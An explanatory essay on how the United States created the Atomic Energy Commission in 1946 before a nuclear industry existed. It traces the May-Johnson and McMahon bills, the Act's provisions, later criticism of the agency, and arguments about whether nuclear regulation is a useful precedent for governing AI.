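# Atomic energy regulation before a nuclear industry existed, and what it suggests for AI

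## How the United States chose a civilian atomic commission

The United States set up an agency to control atomic energy before it had an atomic industry. In August 1946, a year after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency with five members, and put it in charge of the country's bombs, nuclear factories and reactor research. Private companies could not own a power reactor until 1954. The AEC later had to both promote nuclear power and judge its safety, until Congress split the agency in 1974 and gave the regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), some people now cite the 1946 law to show that a government can act before an industry forms, while others cite what followed as a warning.

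### What existed in 1945

Atomic energy comes from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. A reactor holds the reaction at a steady rate and gives off heat, which can make steam to turn a turbine. In a bomb, the reaction multiplies so quickly that the energy comes out in about a millionth of a second.

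Few materials can release substantial energy through a chain reaction. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* called them "fissionable material" and listed plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) found to have this property. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need only a few per cent and a bomb typically needs around 90%, but the same equipment can produce both if the operator keeps enriching. Plutonium forms inside reactors that run on uranium, and a chemical plant can then extract it for weapons. Any programme that makes fuel or runs reactors therefore brings its owner part of the way to a bomb. Congress dealt with this overlap partly by limiting quantities. The AEC could supply researchers with fissionable material, but never enough for one applicant to build a weapon.

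In 1945 all of this belonged to the Manhattan Project, the secret US Army programme that had built the bomb. In a message to Congress on 3 October, President Harry Truman described "two vast industrial plants in Washington and Tennessee" and a large organisation of scientists, engineers and skilled workers (Truman Library, 1945). The Tennessee plant, at Oak Ridge, enriched uranium. The reactors in Washington state made plutonium and discharged their heat into the Columbia River. Nobody had built a reactor to sell electricity. Truman had said in his statement announcing the bombing of Hiroshima that atomic energy could not yet compete commercially with coal, oil and falling water, and that a long period of research would have to come first (*Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb*, Teaching American History).

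So in 1945 the government needed a peacetime owner for the enormous enterprise it had built under war powers. It was not really designing rules for a private industry it expected to emerge. Truman presented the need to Congress as urgent. He said that many of the people who kept the plants running were preparing to leave, largely because they did not know what national policy would be.

### The War Department's bill

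Officials began considering a law well before the first bomb exploded. In July 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the government's wartime science, worked with their colleague Irvin Stewart on a proposal for domestic legislation. In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee, a secret group of political, scientific and industrial figures, to advise on the bomb and what should come after it. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, then wrote a draft for the committee, modeled on the Manhattan Project's structure.

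Their draft provided for nine commissioners, five civilian and four military. The commissioners would serve indefinite terms, and the president would have only limited power to remove them. An administrator and a deputy would run the organisation from day to day. Royall and Marbury wanted experts to control atomic energy with as little political interference as possible. When Truman circulated the draft to the affected agencies in August, only the State Department objected, because it was still trying to work out an international agreement.

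On 7 September, according to a dispatch in New Zealand's Evening Post, *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945), Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to put atomic energy under federal control and ban its private exploitation. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, moved for a joint congressional committee to investigate the whole subject.

The War Department's bill reached Congress on 3 October, the same day as Truman's message. It became known as the May-Johnson bill after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado. May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, gave the bill a single day of hearings, on 9 October. Bush, Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, testified for it. According to Gosling's short official history, *The Manhattan Project*, they argued that the commission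 needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse. In the Senate, Vandenberg held the bill up with a parliamentary manoeuvre.

### The scientists' campaign

The first opposition to the bill came from the project's own laboratories, especially the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and the plant at Oak Ridge. Many of the project's scientists thought the bill would extend military control of research into peacetime, when they expected to publish and talk freely again. Others, including Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer, found it acceptable.

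According to the American Physical Society (APS), the campaign argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy rules would damage science, and that atomic weapons needed international control. The bill's penalties caused particular alarm. A scientist who broke the security rules could face up to ten years in prison and a fine, which Gosling puts at $100,000 and the APS at $10,000. Edward Levi, a law professor whom the Chicago scientists enlisted, also objected, the Nuclear Museum reports, that the government could not support a bill that amounted to a judgement about how best to carry out research.

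The Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists also sent the House committee a petition, which objected mainly to the proposed agency's lack of accountability rather than to military involvement. They wrote that neither the commission nor the administrator would answer to the president or anyone else, and that the agency could use its own security rules to hide its decisions from critics. *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (2021), by the historian Stephanie Hinnershitz for the National WWII Museum, quotes the petition and describes how the scientists organised. They founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small Washington office and one secretary, and found allies in the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a trade union federation. Under pressure, May added a second day of hearings on 18 October, when the physicists Leo Szilard and H. L. Anderson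 testified that so strict a law would keep young scientists out of the field.

Time reported in *The Atomic Age* that some of the scientists were angry enough to talk of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown. The article also said that a House committee had received so many protests that it had begun to overhaul the bill. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of the year.

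It is hard to say how much of this the scientists achieved by themselves. Vandenberg's delay gave them time they could not have won on their own, and he and McMahon had each tried to take charge of the subject before the War Department's bill reached Congress. The protests probably mattered most in the House, where May had intended to move fast and met little resistance from other members.

### From the McMahon bill to the Act

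McMahon persuaded the Senate to create an 11-member Special Committee on Atomic Energy, which he chaired. The committee spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics from scientists. On 20 December 1945 McMahon introduced a substitute for the May-Johnson bill. It replaced the part-time commissioners with five full-time ones and made no exception allowing serving officers to take the posts.

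Groves opposed it. According to Gosling, he thought the security provisions were weak and the military presence too small, and he wanted the armed forces rather than civilians to hold the finished weapons. He also argued that more eminent people would agree to serve if the work were part-time.

Truman sided with McMahon. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, dated 1 February 1946, he asked for a commission "composed exclusively of civilians" whose members would work full-time for the government. Retired officers could serve. He preferred three commissioners because experience had shown larger groups to be unwieldy, but Congress kept five.

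Two weeks later, on 16 February, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected, and the Canadian authorities arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session, where Groves told the senators that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had been giving Soviet agents information about the bomb project. The spy scandal changed the mood, and conservative senators rewrote the bill's section on information. They changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and made data about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it.

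The military also gained a voice through an amendment that bears Vandenberg's name. It created a Military Liaison Committee of War and Navy Department representatives, which the AEC had to consult and keep fully informed on every matter the committee judged to bear on military uses. If the committee objected to something the AEC did or failed to do, it could appeal to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, either of whom could take the matter to the president for a final decision. The committee had no veto, but its right of appeal was fairly strong because the officers on it decided which questions were military.

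The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June 1946, without opposition. The bill met more resistance in the House. On 19 July its members voted 99 to 94 to remove a provision for sharing information on industrial uses with other nations, which Representative Elston of Ohio called an advance promise to share industrial secrets, according to the Evening Star, *Industrial Uses* (1946). They also amended the bill to put one military representative on the commission, and passed it the next day by 265 to 79.

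Most of the House's changes did not last. In the House-Senate conference, the senators insisted on an all-civilian commission until the House backed down. Time named Vandenberg as their leader, although he had earlier given the armed forces a voice. The final Act also restored a guarded form of the sharing provision, which allows reciprocal exchange of industrial information once effective safeguards against destructive use exist. Both houses approved the compromise on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The AEC took over from the Manhattan Project at midnight on 1 January 1947.

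### Was it civilian against military control?

The May-Johnson bill, like McMahon's, provided for a commission with civilian members, and even the War Department's first draft gave civilians five of the nine seats. McMahon presented the fight as a choice between civilian and military control, and most short accounts still do, though that description does not fit the bills very well.

Critics were suspicious of the bill because it expressly allowed military officers to serve as administrator and deputy administrator under the commission. They feared that two full-time officers would dominate part-time commissioners. One clause required the administrator to keep the deputy fully informed, which readers took as a sign that the Army would get the first job and the Navy the second. On this reading, McMahon's insistence on full-time commissioners did as much to secure civilian control as the rule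 about who could serve.

The 1946 Act still gave the military a role. Besides the liaison committee, it required that a member of the armed forces direct the AEC's Division of Military Application, and one of the first five commissioners, Lewis Strauss, had been a rear admiral. It also let the president order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces, so civilian custody of the bomb, which Groves had fought hard against, depended on who was president. Under Truman, the AEC kept almost the whole stockpile, as The President and the Bomb, in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, points out. From Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onward, the armed forces held nearly all of it, although Congress had not substantially changed that part of the law.

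The two camps also had more in common than the slogan suggests. Both wanted the federal government to control atomic energy, and Truman wrote to McMahon that the disadvantages of a government monopoly were small compared with the danger of private ownership. Senators in both camps wanted to keep the secret of the bomb but disagreed about who should guard it, even though scientists insisted, as Time noted in *The Congress*, that there was no secret to guard.

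It might be more accurate to say that the fight was over whether the new agency would answer to elected politicians and how freely scientists could work and publish. The critics of May-Johnson largely won on political control. The president still needed a stated cause to dismiss a commissioner, but commissioners now served fixed terms, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from the House and Senate, oversaw the agency. The critics did much worse on scientific freedom. Scientists had supported McMahon's original bill largely because it was liberal about research, but the Act that Truman signed carried heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets.

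### Main dates

- 1946: Congress passes the Atomic Energy Act, which creates the AEC; the agency starts work on 1 January 1947.
- 1954: Congress rewrites the Act and lets private companies own reactors under AEC licences.
- 1974: Congress votes to break up the AEC and to separate safety regulation from promotion.
- 1975: The NRC takes over the AEC's regulatory work in January.

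## The case for acting before an industry exists

In 1954, when Congress first let private companies own reactors, the AEC already owned the country's enriched uranium and plutonium and the large plants that made them, and it decided which technical data outsiders could see. Congress had given it this control in 1946, when hardly anyone had private money in atomic energy. The case for early authority is that establishing such control would have been far harder ten or fifteen years later, once companies had built reactors and their customers relied on the electricity.

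### What the Act put in the AEC's hands

The U.S. Congress began by setting up the agency. Under section 2 of the 1946 Act, the five commissioners could hold no other job, and the president could dismiss them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. The first commissioners' terms all ended two years after the Act became law. Later commissioners were to serve five years each, with one seat opening every year. The president also chose nine civilians for a committee to advise on scientific and technical questions.

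Section 4 made the AEC the only lawful owner of plants that produced fissionable material, apart from research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone building or selling equipment for such a plant needed a licence. Because a uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, the ownership rule also kept private companies from owning a full-sized nuclear power station.

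Section 5 gave the AEC ownership of all fissionable material, including any produced in future. It could distribute the material for research, medical treatment or licensed uses, but it remained the owner. It had to take material back from anyone who broke its safety standards or used it for a purpose not stated in the application. The rules were lighter for raw uranium and thorium, which the Act called "source material". People could own source material, but once it had left the ground they needed a licence to sell, receive or export more than trivial amounts.

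Section 7 covered civilian uses. When the AEC judged that an industrial or commercial use had become practical, it had to write a report for the president giving the facts, estimating the social, political, economic and international effects, and recommending any new laws it thought necessary. The president then passed the report to Congress. The AEC could not license the use until Congress had had the report for 90 days in session, not counting adjournments of more than three days. After that, the AEC could issue licenses without Congress's approval, unless Congress had passed a law against the use.

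The licences gave their holders little security. Each ran for a fixed period, none was exclusive, and the AEC could revoke one at any time. Licensees had to share technical information with the agency so that more companies could enter the field. Section 7 also required the AEC to act if a licence might help to create or maintain a monopoly. It had to either refuse the licence or, in consultation with the Attorney General, attach conditions to prevent that result. The agency could therefore still license a dominant company under such conditions.

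Section 7 also barred licences for any activity that produced fissionable material outside research and the AEC's own plants, and this restriction probably mattered more. Ordinary power reactors produce such material, so the 90-day procedure could have opened the way to some uses of atomic energy, but not to privately owned reactors of this kind. Congress would have to change the law to allow those, as it did in 1954.

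Section 10 controlled information. The secret category, "restricted data", covered the use of fissionable material to produce power as well as the design of weapons, except for data that the AEC decided could be published without harm. To get a licence, a company had to promise in writing to keep such data from any employee until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated them and the AEC had cleared them. Someone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be executed if the jury recommended it.

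Section 11 abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. It also stopped patent owners from enforcing their patents against researchers in the field. For civilian inventions, the AEC could declare a patent "affected with the public interest", and any licensee could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty.

Finally, section 15 created the Joint Committee, with nine senators and nine representatives. No party could hold more than five seats from either chamber. The AEC had to keep the committee fully informed of its activities, and every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy went to the committee. The committee could summon witnesses and hire its own experts, so Congress did not have to depend on the AEC to understand the subject.

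A company that wanted to enter the field had to go to the AEC for fuel, equipment, information and permission. This gave the agency a great deal of leverage to refuse, delay or change the company's plans. In *Federal Control of Health and Safety Standards*, the law professor Estep (1954) explained that ownership is a strong source of leverage because a government may attach conditions when it lends or sells what it owns. American courts had accepted this for more than a century. In 1840 the Supreme Court upheld the government's right to lease out lead mines on public land on terms that the leaseholder disliked. Estep thought Congress could, on the same ground, make safety standards a condition of receiving fissionable material, and the AEC could cut off future deliveries to companies that did not comply. A regulator without such property usually has to find a violation and then defend a penalty.

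Estep also saw a possible limit to this power. Private reactors would produce their own fissionable material, and if Congress let companies own it and sell it to each other, the courts might hold that the government's rights as an owner did not cover it.

### Few owners and no customers

The Act promised just compensation for any private property it took, and an owner who disliked the AEC's offer could accept half of it and sue for the rest. This could have been expensive, but there was little to take. The government had paid for the bomb project and owned its plants, which the president was to transfer to the AEC under section 9. In *Patents and Atomic Energy*, Newman and Miller cite Senate testimony that inventors had also assigned all the principal inventions to the government, though they were not sure they believed it. Few people knew what was in the patent applications, and the naval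 captain in charge told senators that the Patent Office kept them in separate safes.

A few private claims did exist. Enrico Fermi's team had patented its work on slow neutrons, and G. M. Giannini & Co. applied for compensation under section 11. *Slow Neutrons*, a history of that patent from 1938 to 1953, says the government acquired the patent slowly, through bargaining. Buying out an industry with reactors, fuel and supply contracts would have been much harder than acquiring one patent.

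No company had an atomic business to defend, but Congress still faced lobbying over patents. The American Bar Association, the National Association of Manufacturers and the House Patents Committee all objected to section 11, according to *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. Newman and Miller thought the conflict between security and private property was more bitter here than anywhere else in the Act. At one stage the House replaced the Senate's patent provisions with a version, written by a senior member of that committee, that made no arrangement for keeping atomic inventions secret. A patent has to describe an invention fully enough for a skilled person to copy it, so under the House's version the Patent Office could have published details of how to make fissionable material. The final Act kept the Senate's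 provisions.

This episode is probably the best evidence that the lack of owners mattered. As Newman and Miller pointed out, the same House that was ready to give up secrecy for patents had voted for the death penalty for people who disclosed restricted data. A bomb secret is equally dangerous in a letter and in a patent, but patents belonged, or might one day belong, to somebody. This weakens the argument that Congress acted so boldly in 1946 because of the bomb, and that the absence of an industry had little to do with it. The Department of Justice (1957) later took roughly that view, describing the Act as the product of a time when fear of the atom's destructive force overshadowed any commercial promise. The contrast between the House's two positions is telling, even though Newman was not a neutral witness, having been counsel to the Senate committee that produced the bill.

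The rules for uranium mining fit the same pattern, though less clearly. Mine owners and prospectors already existed in 1946, and Congress treated them fairly gently. It left valid claims on public land alone, required no reports on ore still in the ground and allowed the AEC to guarantee prices. But Congress had other reasons for this. Raw uranium needs a lot of processing before it can be used in a bomb, and the government wanted people to find more of it.

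No household or factory bought atomic electricity, so the 90-day wait didn't interrupt anyone's supply or sales. Congress was strictest about uses that nobody yet had and more lenient toward researchers and doctors, who were the closest thing to existing customers. Section 7 exempted research and development and equipment used in medical treatment from licensing, and section 5 required the AEC to give both groups preference when it distributed radioactive by-products.

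The absence of an industry mattered less for the rules on the commission and the Joint Committee, but it probably helped. Congress could more easily require commissioners to give up all other business when there were no atomic companies for them to leave or return to. It could also send every atomic energy bill to one committee without taking away an industry that other committees already oversaw.

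None of this protected the AEC from party politics. The first commissioners' terms were due to expire together on 1 August 1948, in an election year, and Truman renominated them for staggered terms of one to five years. Republican leaders would not let the Senate consider the nominations, and Congress passed a stopgap bill instead. Truman complained that the bill surrounded the programme with uncertainty and partisanship (Truman Library, 1948), but he signed it because otherwise he could have made only temporary appointments.

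### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known version of the general argument for acting early comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what people now call Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, society could still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

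A technology becomes harder to control partly through what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies and people's habits adapt to it, and it becomes hard to change one part without disturbing the rest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts more emphasis on politics, as more people and companies come to have an interest in keeping the technology. Electricity supply also has a feedback loop. Planners build power stations because they expect demand to grow, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast then looks correct.

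Collingridge also used the term "control cost" for the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. He expected problems with technologies that take a long time to build, come in large units, tie up a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. Nuclear power has all these features and was one of his main cases.

Congress had accepted the premise of the dilemma 34 years earlier. In Section 1 of the Act, it found that the effects of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined", that the field involved "unknown factors", and that any law would therefore need revising from time to time. Collingridge used a similar phrase, "a whole bundle of unknown factors", which Liebert and Schmidt (2010) quote in a note to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*.

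Congress dealt with its ignorance by taking control first and putting off the decision about use. When nobody knows what a new technology will do, the people who want to go ahead usually have the advantage, because opponents cannot yet show any harm. Section 7 reversed this by barring the AEC from licensing a use until it had studied that use and Congress had had time to consider the study. Even then, licences would have run for a fixed period and the AEC could have revoked them, so mistakes would have been fairly easy to correct, at least on paper. The AEC also had to report to Congress every January and July and could recommend further legislation.

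Congress revised the 1946 Act eight years later, as it had expected to. The reference article *Atomic Energy Acts* contrasts the doubt expressed in 1946 with the 1954 Act's declaration that atomic energy was capable of peaceful as well as military use. No company yet owned a power reactor, so Congress could rewrite the rules without taking anything away from an existing owner.

The Act was much better at keeping control than at producing the knowledge to use it well. People mostly discover a technology's social effects by living with it, and a ban on use delays that experience. The AEC's report would have been a forecast written by the agency that had developed the technology. Congress tried to make up for this by telling the AEC to support research by private and public institutions, and to distribute enough fissionable material for widespread independent research. But section 10 kept many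 of the results from outsiders. This would have troubled Collingridge, who thought open criticism was how societies catch their mistakes. According to Genus and Stirling, he believed official secrecy was one of the things that protected experts from having their biases found out. He also favoured small, flexible units and a range of technical options, which a single agency with enormous plants could hardly offer.

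It is also unclear whether 1946 counts as early. Liebert and Schmidt complain that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, and here the answer depends on the use of atomic energy. Congress was years ahead of the technology for electricity but late for weapons, since the factories were running and the United States had already used two bombs on cities. The worst that fissionable material could do was known by then, which made strict control easier to justify than Collingridge's account would suggest. The main unknown was how civilian power would turn out.

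*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that later experience has shown Collingridge's dilemma to be less disabling than its starkest versions imply. One of its main examples is nuclear power, which Collingridge had seen as the clearest case of the dilemma. According to the article, the risks were hard to calculate, but they came from a fairly small number of facilities, technically competent organisations ran those facilities, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. If that is right, the AEC's early start may matter somewhat less than it appears. Some of the control credited to good timing would have come from the technology itself, which needs large, conspicuous plants regardless of who owns them or when the law is passed.

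### The government as producer

The government was the only incumbent in 1946. The New Republic (1947) described the AEC and everything it controlled as the biggest industrial enterprise in the United States, ahead of General Motors and U.S. Steel. According to a history from the Idaho National Laboratory, the monopoly was once known as an "island of socialism". For most of the AEC's early work there was no private owner for it to regulate, although the Act's powers look like those of an exceptionally strong regulator.

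Contractors did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors in Washington state, Union Carbide ran enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The AEC owned the sites and what they produced.

Section 4 set the terms for companies that made fissionable material under contract. They could not subcontract the work without permission. They had to file reports, follow the AEC's safety and security rules and accept frequent inspections by its employees. At least once a year the president decided how much fissionable material the plants should produce. The AEC could pay in advance, and it could award contracts without advertising for bids if it certified that security required this.

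This arrangement gave the agency firm control over its contractors, but as their customer. If the AEC wanted a reactor run differently, it could tell the contractor to make the change. The contractor had not put its own money into the plant and had no product of its own to sell. A regulator of private industry deals with owners who have chosen a design, borrowed to build it and promised investors a return, and who may go to court or to Congress if the regulator asks for expensive changes.

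The AEC's early safety record is weak evidence about regulation. Estep called the record remarkable and credited stringent standards. He may have been right, but the agency was applying those standards to its own operations, and secrecy limited what outsiders could check. The record shows that a government can run a dangerous industry under its own strict rules, but it is little guide to how the same agency would treat a company that could refuse to comply.

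The contractor system also weakens the idea that the AEC came before the industry, because some of the contractors went on to become that industry. General Electric learned to run reactors at public expense and then sold them to electric utilities. During its monopoly, the government was training the companies that the AEC would later have to license.

### The version that rests on 1954

In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American national security research institute, draw a favourable lesson for AI from nuclear regulation. They argue that a country facing both a rival great power and a disruptive technology needs clear, centralised federal rules that encourage commercial development. Their model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which they credit with helping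 the United States to safely innovate and lead in civilian and military nuclear technology for generations. They discuss the 1946 Act mainly as the law that Congress had to revise.

The 1954 Act is also an example of acting early, since Congress passed it before there was a commercial power industry. Congress had written the 1946 Act to keep private owners out until it knew more, but it wrote the 1954 Act to bring them in under licence.

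The 1954 Act also depended on the 1946 Act. By 1954 the AEC had spent more than seven years as owner of the material and employer of many of the experts. Estep, writing that January, expected the first private operators to have to get their fissionable material from the agency. A government that copied only the 1954 Act would have the licences without the fuel, plants and expertise that gave the AEC its leverage. Anyone who relies on the 1946 Act instead has to accept that this leverage came from a state monopoly, which fits badly with de La Bruyère and Picarsic's hopes for commercial development.

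## Three criticisms of the atomic precedent

Supporters of early authority think no later government could have established the AEC's control over fuel, plants and information. Critics of the precedent disagree about what was wrong with it. Some think the AEC grew too attached to the technology to regulate it strictly enough. Others think the AEC, or the NRC after it, held the technology back by regulating it too strictly. A third group thinks the history is a poor guide to AI regardless of who is right about reactors. People often combine these objections, although the first two can hardly both be true of the same decision.

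### An agency that needed growth

The 1954 Act required the AEC to keep making weapons, encourage private atomic power and protect the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2000), the NRC's historian, J. Samuel Walker, calls these three duties in many respects "inseparable and incompatible".

Critics of the joint mandate object to how it led the AEC to measure its own success, and their argument doesn't depend on anyone there being corrupt or careless. The chairman can show Congress a working reactor as a result, but has only a delay to explain when engineers settle a safety question before construction begins. According to Walker, AEC officials found it easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors. He thinks they considered development more urgent than safety, but didn't rank it higher.

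Several things pushed the agency the same way. Congress funded civilian reactors and wanted progress in return. The Joint Committee kept threatening to make the AEC build prototype plants itself if private firms held back. The AEC's staff also had their own reasons to favour expansion. Most people who understood reactors in the 1950s had learned by developing them, and a growing industry offered them better careers. In the mid-1950s the Joint Committee's staff considered giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. This was a sensible practical objection, but it also shows how far safety expertise depended on development work.

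The Joint Committee, which oversaw the agency for Congress, wanted growth too. Harold Green, a law professor, had worked in the AEC's legal office in 1953 and 1954 and helped to draft the 1954 Act. In *Nuclear Power*, Green (1973) calls the committee "uniquely aggressive and expansion-minded" and says that Congress almost always approved its proposals. On Green's account, the committee was independent of the agency but at least as keen on reactors, so it was unlikely to restrain the agency.

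Green also points out that AEC regulation started from the assumption that nuclear plants should exist. A safety reviewer could ask for a thicker wall or a better cooling system, but not whether the region would be better off without the plant. In *Nuclear Power Licensing and Regulation*, Green (1972) describes licensing hearings in which the AEC and the applicant were typically allied against members of the public. The objectors were disputing whether the benefits justified the risk, which Green considered a political question. They could not get a proper hearing in Congress because so few people controlled atomic policy there, so they had to fight over technical details instead. He doubted that these contests did enough good to justify their cost and delay.

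This bears on the case for early authority because it concerns whether the AEC could use its leverage. An agency that owns all the fuel can refuse to supply a company. But if Congress and the president want private reactors soon, the company knows that a refusal would also make the agency look like a failure. Green argues that the national commitment to rapid development by private enterprise gave the industry "considerable bargaining leverage".

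Green thought the same commitment had removed a useful check on the pace of development. Normally, he argued, a prudent company will not adopt a dangerous technology until it can buy insurance, and insurers raise their limits gradually as they gain experience. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which backed private insurance with government cover and capped total liability per accident. Companies could then build larger reactors, closer to cities, without having to account for the full cost of a disaster. The pace therefore depended more on the AEC's safety rules, although regulators also need experience to regulate well. Green admitted that he had little authority for this analysis beyond what he took to be sound economic logic.

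He would have preferred to keep the policy of 1946 for longer, with the AEC building demonstration plants at its own remote sites until utilities, investors and insurers were willing to accept the risk. Representative Chet Holifield, a senior member of the Joint Committee, had made much the same case in 1957. He argued that if the risks were negligible, the government had no reason to take on the liability, and if they were substantial, the reactors belonged at isolated sites under government control.

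So the promotion argument, at least as Green makes it, is a criticism of the 1954 Act more than of the 1946 Act. A longer monopoly would have exposed fewer people to the AEC's mistakes, but I don't think it would have cured the conflict of interest, since the AEC would still have been judging its own reactors.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, raises the same issue between countries because it both promotes and controls nuclear technology. Law and Ho (2023) look to this joint mission for lessons about AI in *Can a dual mandate be a model*. They cite Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* and Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation*, which examine links between civilian nuclear assistance and the spread of weapons. The danger is that an agency that promotes nuclear technology may help spread the weapons it is meant to contain.

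The IAEA had a better reason than the AEC for both promoting and overseeing nuclear energy. Governments can refuse to join an international body, and the offer of civilian technology gives them an incentive to accept inspectors. American companies had to obey American law whether or not the AEC helped them, so the IAEA's example does little to justify giving a domestic agency both jobs.

Supporters of the AEC answer more directly that promoters also fear accidents. Walker notes that people who wanted nuclear power knew a disaster could destroy the young industry or set it back by years. That fear would have restrained them less if a disaster seemed unlikely or distant. Commissioners served five-year terms, but a reactor licence could last forty years, so an accident could happen long after the commissioners who approved the reactor had left office.

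### The cost of caution

AEC officials also worried about regulating too much. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby said the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the benefits of atomic energy at birth. People who oppose a nuclear-style agency for AI now make a similar argument, and they can cite the later history of reactors as evidence.

Part of the argument is that a regulator is easy to blame for approving a reactor that fails, but harder to blame for rejecting one that would have run safely, because nobody can identify the people who would have had cheaper electricity or cleaner air. Officials who want to keep their jobs will therefore delay approval by asking for more studies.

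Suppose a project would bring benefits worth B and has a probability p of causing an accident that does harm C. Ignoring other effects, society gains on average if B is greater than p × C. If officials get credit for only a tenth of the benefits but take all the blame for an accident, they will approve the project only if B is more than ten times p × C, and will turn down many projects that would have done more good than harm. If they get full credit for the benefits but only a tenth of the blame, they will approve projects whose expected harm is almost ten times the benefit.

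As Green describes it, the AEC seems not to have had enough to lose from an accident, while the NRC's critics describe an agency that gains too little from a success. Both accounts could be right, since they cover different periods. If so, Congress may have replaced one bias with another in 1974, when it separated safety regulation from the promotion of atomic energy.

The Trump administration has adopted the complaint about caution. In 2025 it accused the NRC of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" instead of efficiently promoting nuclear energy (quoted in The Spectator's *How should AI be regulated?*, 2025). The NRC later proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor rules to carry out an executive order to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Anyone persuaded by Green would see that order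 as a partial return to the joint mandate.

The Spectator essay also criticizes the scope of the law. It compares the AEC to an imaginary Department of Electricity, set up in 1900 to write one code for every use of electric power. Such a department would have needed rules for houses, aeroplanes, telephones and toasters, and it would have failed. Industrial countries instead put wiring rules into building codes and tested toasters as consumer products. The essay argues that existing regulators should handle AI the same way, by updating their rules for factories, warehouses and delivery vehicles.

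The essay argues that AI companies should have to follow the rules that bind their competitors. It also criticises American governments for giving internet businesses special treatment, such as letting Uber ignore taxi licensing laws.

The comparison to an imaginary Department of Electricity is a good argument against an agency responsible for everything that contains AI. It describes the AEC less well, because the AEC controlled a short list of materials, the plants that made or used them, and the associated information. It did not write safety rules for every appliance that ran on reactor electricity. An AI agency that licensed only the most capable models would resemble the AEC more than the Department of Electricity.

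Regulators could also learn about electricity by trial and error, because faulty wiring usually burns down only one building and inspectors can improve the code after each fire. They can't safely learn about reactor meltdowns that way. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether AI is more like wiring or a reactor. The Spectator largely assumes it is like wiring when it dismisses fears of malevolent superintelligence as owing more to science fiction than to science.

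Critics also object that the 1946 Act came too early, before anyone could learn what atomic energy was good for. The Act's secrecy rules give this objection some support. At the Joint Committee's 1953 hearings on civilian atomic power, spokesmen for private firms said they could make progress only if the government eased its restrictions on technical data.

An opinion piece summarised by OODA Loop, a technology news site, goes further and uses the AEC as a warning against nationalising AI. It argues that the government put weapons ahead of electricity, which might otherwise have become almost free over time. That is hard to believe. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, spoke in 1954 of power "too cheap to meter", but Walker calls this a far-fetched, long-term hope and says Strauss knew that the heavy investment required was a major obstacle. Green adds that many companies that rushed in after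 1954 soon decided they were a long way from breaking even. The 1946 Act probably delayed private experiments more than it delayed cheap power.

Critics of restriction also disagree about which defect to blame. The Spectator reports that many energy analysts trace the slowdown in new plants to the concentration of authority in the AEC and NRC. An article in the January/February 1978 issue of Regulation, a magazine in the Cato Institute's online archive, argued nearly the reverse, that many agencies could reject a power station but no single body could give it final approval. A reformer who accepts the 1978 diagnosis might want a stronger central authority that could approve plants as well as refuse them.

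### Whether AI is enough like atomic energy

The comparison with nuclear regulation remains popular. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's former safety lead had called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" in releases of frontier models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023. A month later, in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) replied for the British institute Chatham House that the technologies were very different and the model would suit AI badly.

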